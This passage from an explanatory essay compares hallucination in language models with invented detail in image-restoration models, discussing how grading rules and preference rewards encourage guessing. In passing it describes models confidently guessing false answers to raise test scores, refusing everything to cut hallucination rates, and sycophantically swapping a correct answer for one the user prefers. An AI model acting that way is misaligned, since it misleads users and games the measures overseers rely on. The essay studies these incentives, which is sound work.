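The analogy does not hold for how outputs persuade people. A language model can support a false answer with arguments, citations and a confident tone, while a restored picture has only its appearance. Appearance alone may be enough, because people tend to take a sharp photograph as a record of what was there.

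### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models can hallucinate even when the user has no opinion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors, because a model that can't distinguish false statements from facts will sometimes produce false ones, and that they persist because most tests reward guessing.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and 0 by admitting uncertainty, so it should always guess. If the test takes off a point for a wrong answer, a guess earns

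$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 1 = -0.4$$

and "I don't know" becomes the better choice. In general, with a penalty of $c$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$. That is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 75% for a penalty of 3.

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, makes the same criticism of grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Its own test of factual knowledge subtracts wrong answers from right ones and takes nothing off for declining to answer. The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*).

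The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The gap between models in the published scores also depends heavily on the grading rule. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly and, given its hallucination rate of 4%, about 2% incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5's net score and hallucination rate imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. With a point deducted for each wrong answer, the two models score almost the same, at 46 and 48. Without that penalty, Opus would lead by 17 points.

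A model can become more accurate without guessing more. On an earlier set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%, while its accuracy was slightly higher.

None of these figures isolates the effect of preference tuning. The models differ in size, training data and every stage of training, and some of the gap may come from deliberately training models to decline. Measuring the effect of preference tuning would require running the test on one model before and after it, with everything else unchanged.

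### Blur as a way of not answering

A restoration model can leave a region blurred, much as a language model can decline to answer. It could also return an uncertainty map, a second image that marks where its restorations differ. But preference rewards do little to encourage either, since a no-reference score penalizes blur but not a crisp false digit.

This is a stronger incentive to guess than the one Kalai and colleagues describe. The table simplifies each grading rule to 0, 1 or −1:

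| Grading rule | Right | Wrong | No answer or blur | When guessing pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam | 1 | 0 | 0 | With any chance of being right |
| Exam with a penalty | 1 | −1 | 0 | When the chance is above 50% |
| No-reference quality score | 1 | 1 | 0 | Always |
| Reward for an exact match | 1 | 0 | 0 | With any chance of being right |

On the ordinary exam, a guess earns less on average when it is less likely to be right, whereas the quality score gives a sharp digit full marks even if it has no chance of being right.

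The last row is the faithful reward from the wall example, and it follows the same rule as the ordinary exam. Comparing outputs with the ground truth therefore doesn't remove the incentive to guess if blur earns no more than a wrong answer. The model will still guess, but it will choose the most likely answer instead of the prettiest, which is an improvement.

Squared error discourages guessing. If a pixel was equally likely to be 0 or 200, the best answer is 100, a grey between the two. If the chance of 200 is 95%, the best answer is 190, so the output moves towards 200 only as far as the evidence supports. Language-model exams usually lack such a rule, while image restoration started with one and moved away from it because the pictures looked bad.

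Ren and colleagues' results fit this account. Training SeeSR on squared error alone lowered its MUSIQ score sharply, but GPT-4o, instructed not to penalize blur, found fewer hallucinations in the restored images.

If a score penalizes only false content, an image restoration model could get a perfect score by producing a plain grey rectangle. A language model could likewise reduce its hallucination rate to zero by refusing every question. LFM3-1.7B, which is much smaller than the leading models, has one of the lowest hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis lists, at 8%. Because refusing questions can lower the rate, Artificial Analysis also reports a net score that rewards correct answers.

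A reward for restoring number plates could work the same way. It might give 1 point for a correct character, 0 for one left too blurred to read, and −9 for a wrong one. Guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 90%. A designer could choose a milder penalty for holiday photographs. Training this way requires the correct characters, which are available when researchers degrade sharp photographs themselves.

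Blur is still a poor substitute for "I don't know", because viewers may not recognize it as an admission of uncertainty. They may blame the camera, or read a smear of several possible digits as one of them. The confusion can be worse in a scan, where smooth tissue may look healthy rather than unmeasured. In Iagaru and colleagues' test, the reconstruction that left out the cyst looked like a normal brain.

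An uncertainty map is more explicit, but providing one does not raise a score computed from the restored picture alone. A map made by comparing outputs from different seeds would also show no warning if a tuned model drew the same wrong digit every time.

### Where restoration is different

A restoration model usually receives only a degraded picture, which doesn't show whether the user hopes an unclear digit is a 0 or an 8. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias behind sycophancy in language models as a preference for whatever view the user has expressed, so raters can favour opposite answers to the same question from different people. In restoration, by contrast, the preference for sharp texture doesn't depend on who is asking.

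This difference disappears if the model accepts written instructions. A detective could upload a number plate and type that the middle digit is probably an 8. Researchers could measure the effect of this suggestion with Yao and colleagues' method. Suppose 0, 1 and 8 appear equally often without the suggestion, but with it, 8 appears in 80 of 100 outputs and the other two in 10 each. The odds of the digit being 8 rather than 1 have risen from even to eight to one, which is a push of 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8). Repeating the test before and after preference tuning would show whether the tuning made the model more likely to draw what the user expected.

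Some deference to the detective would be reasonable, because the suggestion would add evidence missing from the photograph if the detective had seen the car. But the model can't determine whether the detective saw it, and the finished picture wouldn't show that the 8 came from the detective rather than the camera.

A restored image can also be checked against the input, unlike an answer that an assistant gives from memory. A language model's summary can be checked against the source document in a similar way. But the number plates with a 0, a 1 and an 8 would all pass the check against the input image.

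Those remaining errors are easier to correct in text than in restored images. A reader can often look up a date of birth that an assistant got wrong, but if a model restores the wrong digit on a license plate, the correct one may survive only on the car itself or in another recording.

Restoration researchers can produce as much training data with known answers as they like by degrading sharp photographs. Language-model developers have comparable data for arithmetic and programming, but not for advice or essays. Restoration researchers could therefore rely less on human approval than language-model developers do, but they often use no-reference scores, which rate an image without comparing it to the original.

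### Sycophancy or hallucination

Invented detail resembles hallucination more than sycophancy. Invented detail and hallucination both arise when a model lacks the information to answer and the grading rewards a plausible guess more than an admission of ignorance. Both also appear without preference tuning. For example, the false blood vessel in the 2020 fastMRI challenge came from a network with no preference reward.

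A restoration model's behaviour begins to resemble sycophancy when the evidence favours one answer and the reward favours another. In the wall example, smooth walls were more likely, but brick earned more approval, and the reward made the model show smooth walls less than half as often for the same input. An assistant does something similar when it replaces a correct answer with one the user prefers.

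Preference tuning is more likely to make a restoration model abandon the likelier answer for a more pleasing one when the reward doesn't include the ground truth and the input favours the right answer without settling it. If the input settles the answer, the reward can't change much. If the input gives no information and the possible originals are equally common, no answer is likelier than the others. Even when both conditions hold, the model's outputs are fitted to general taste rather than to one person's beliefs. For sycophancy in the full sense, the model would also have to be given information about what the user hopes to see.
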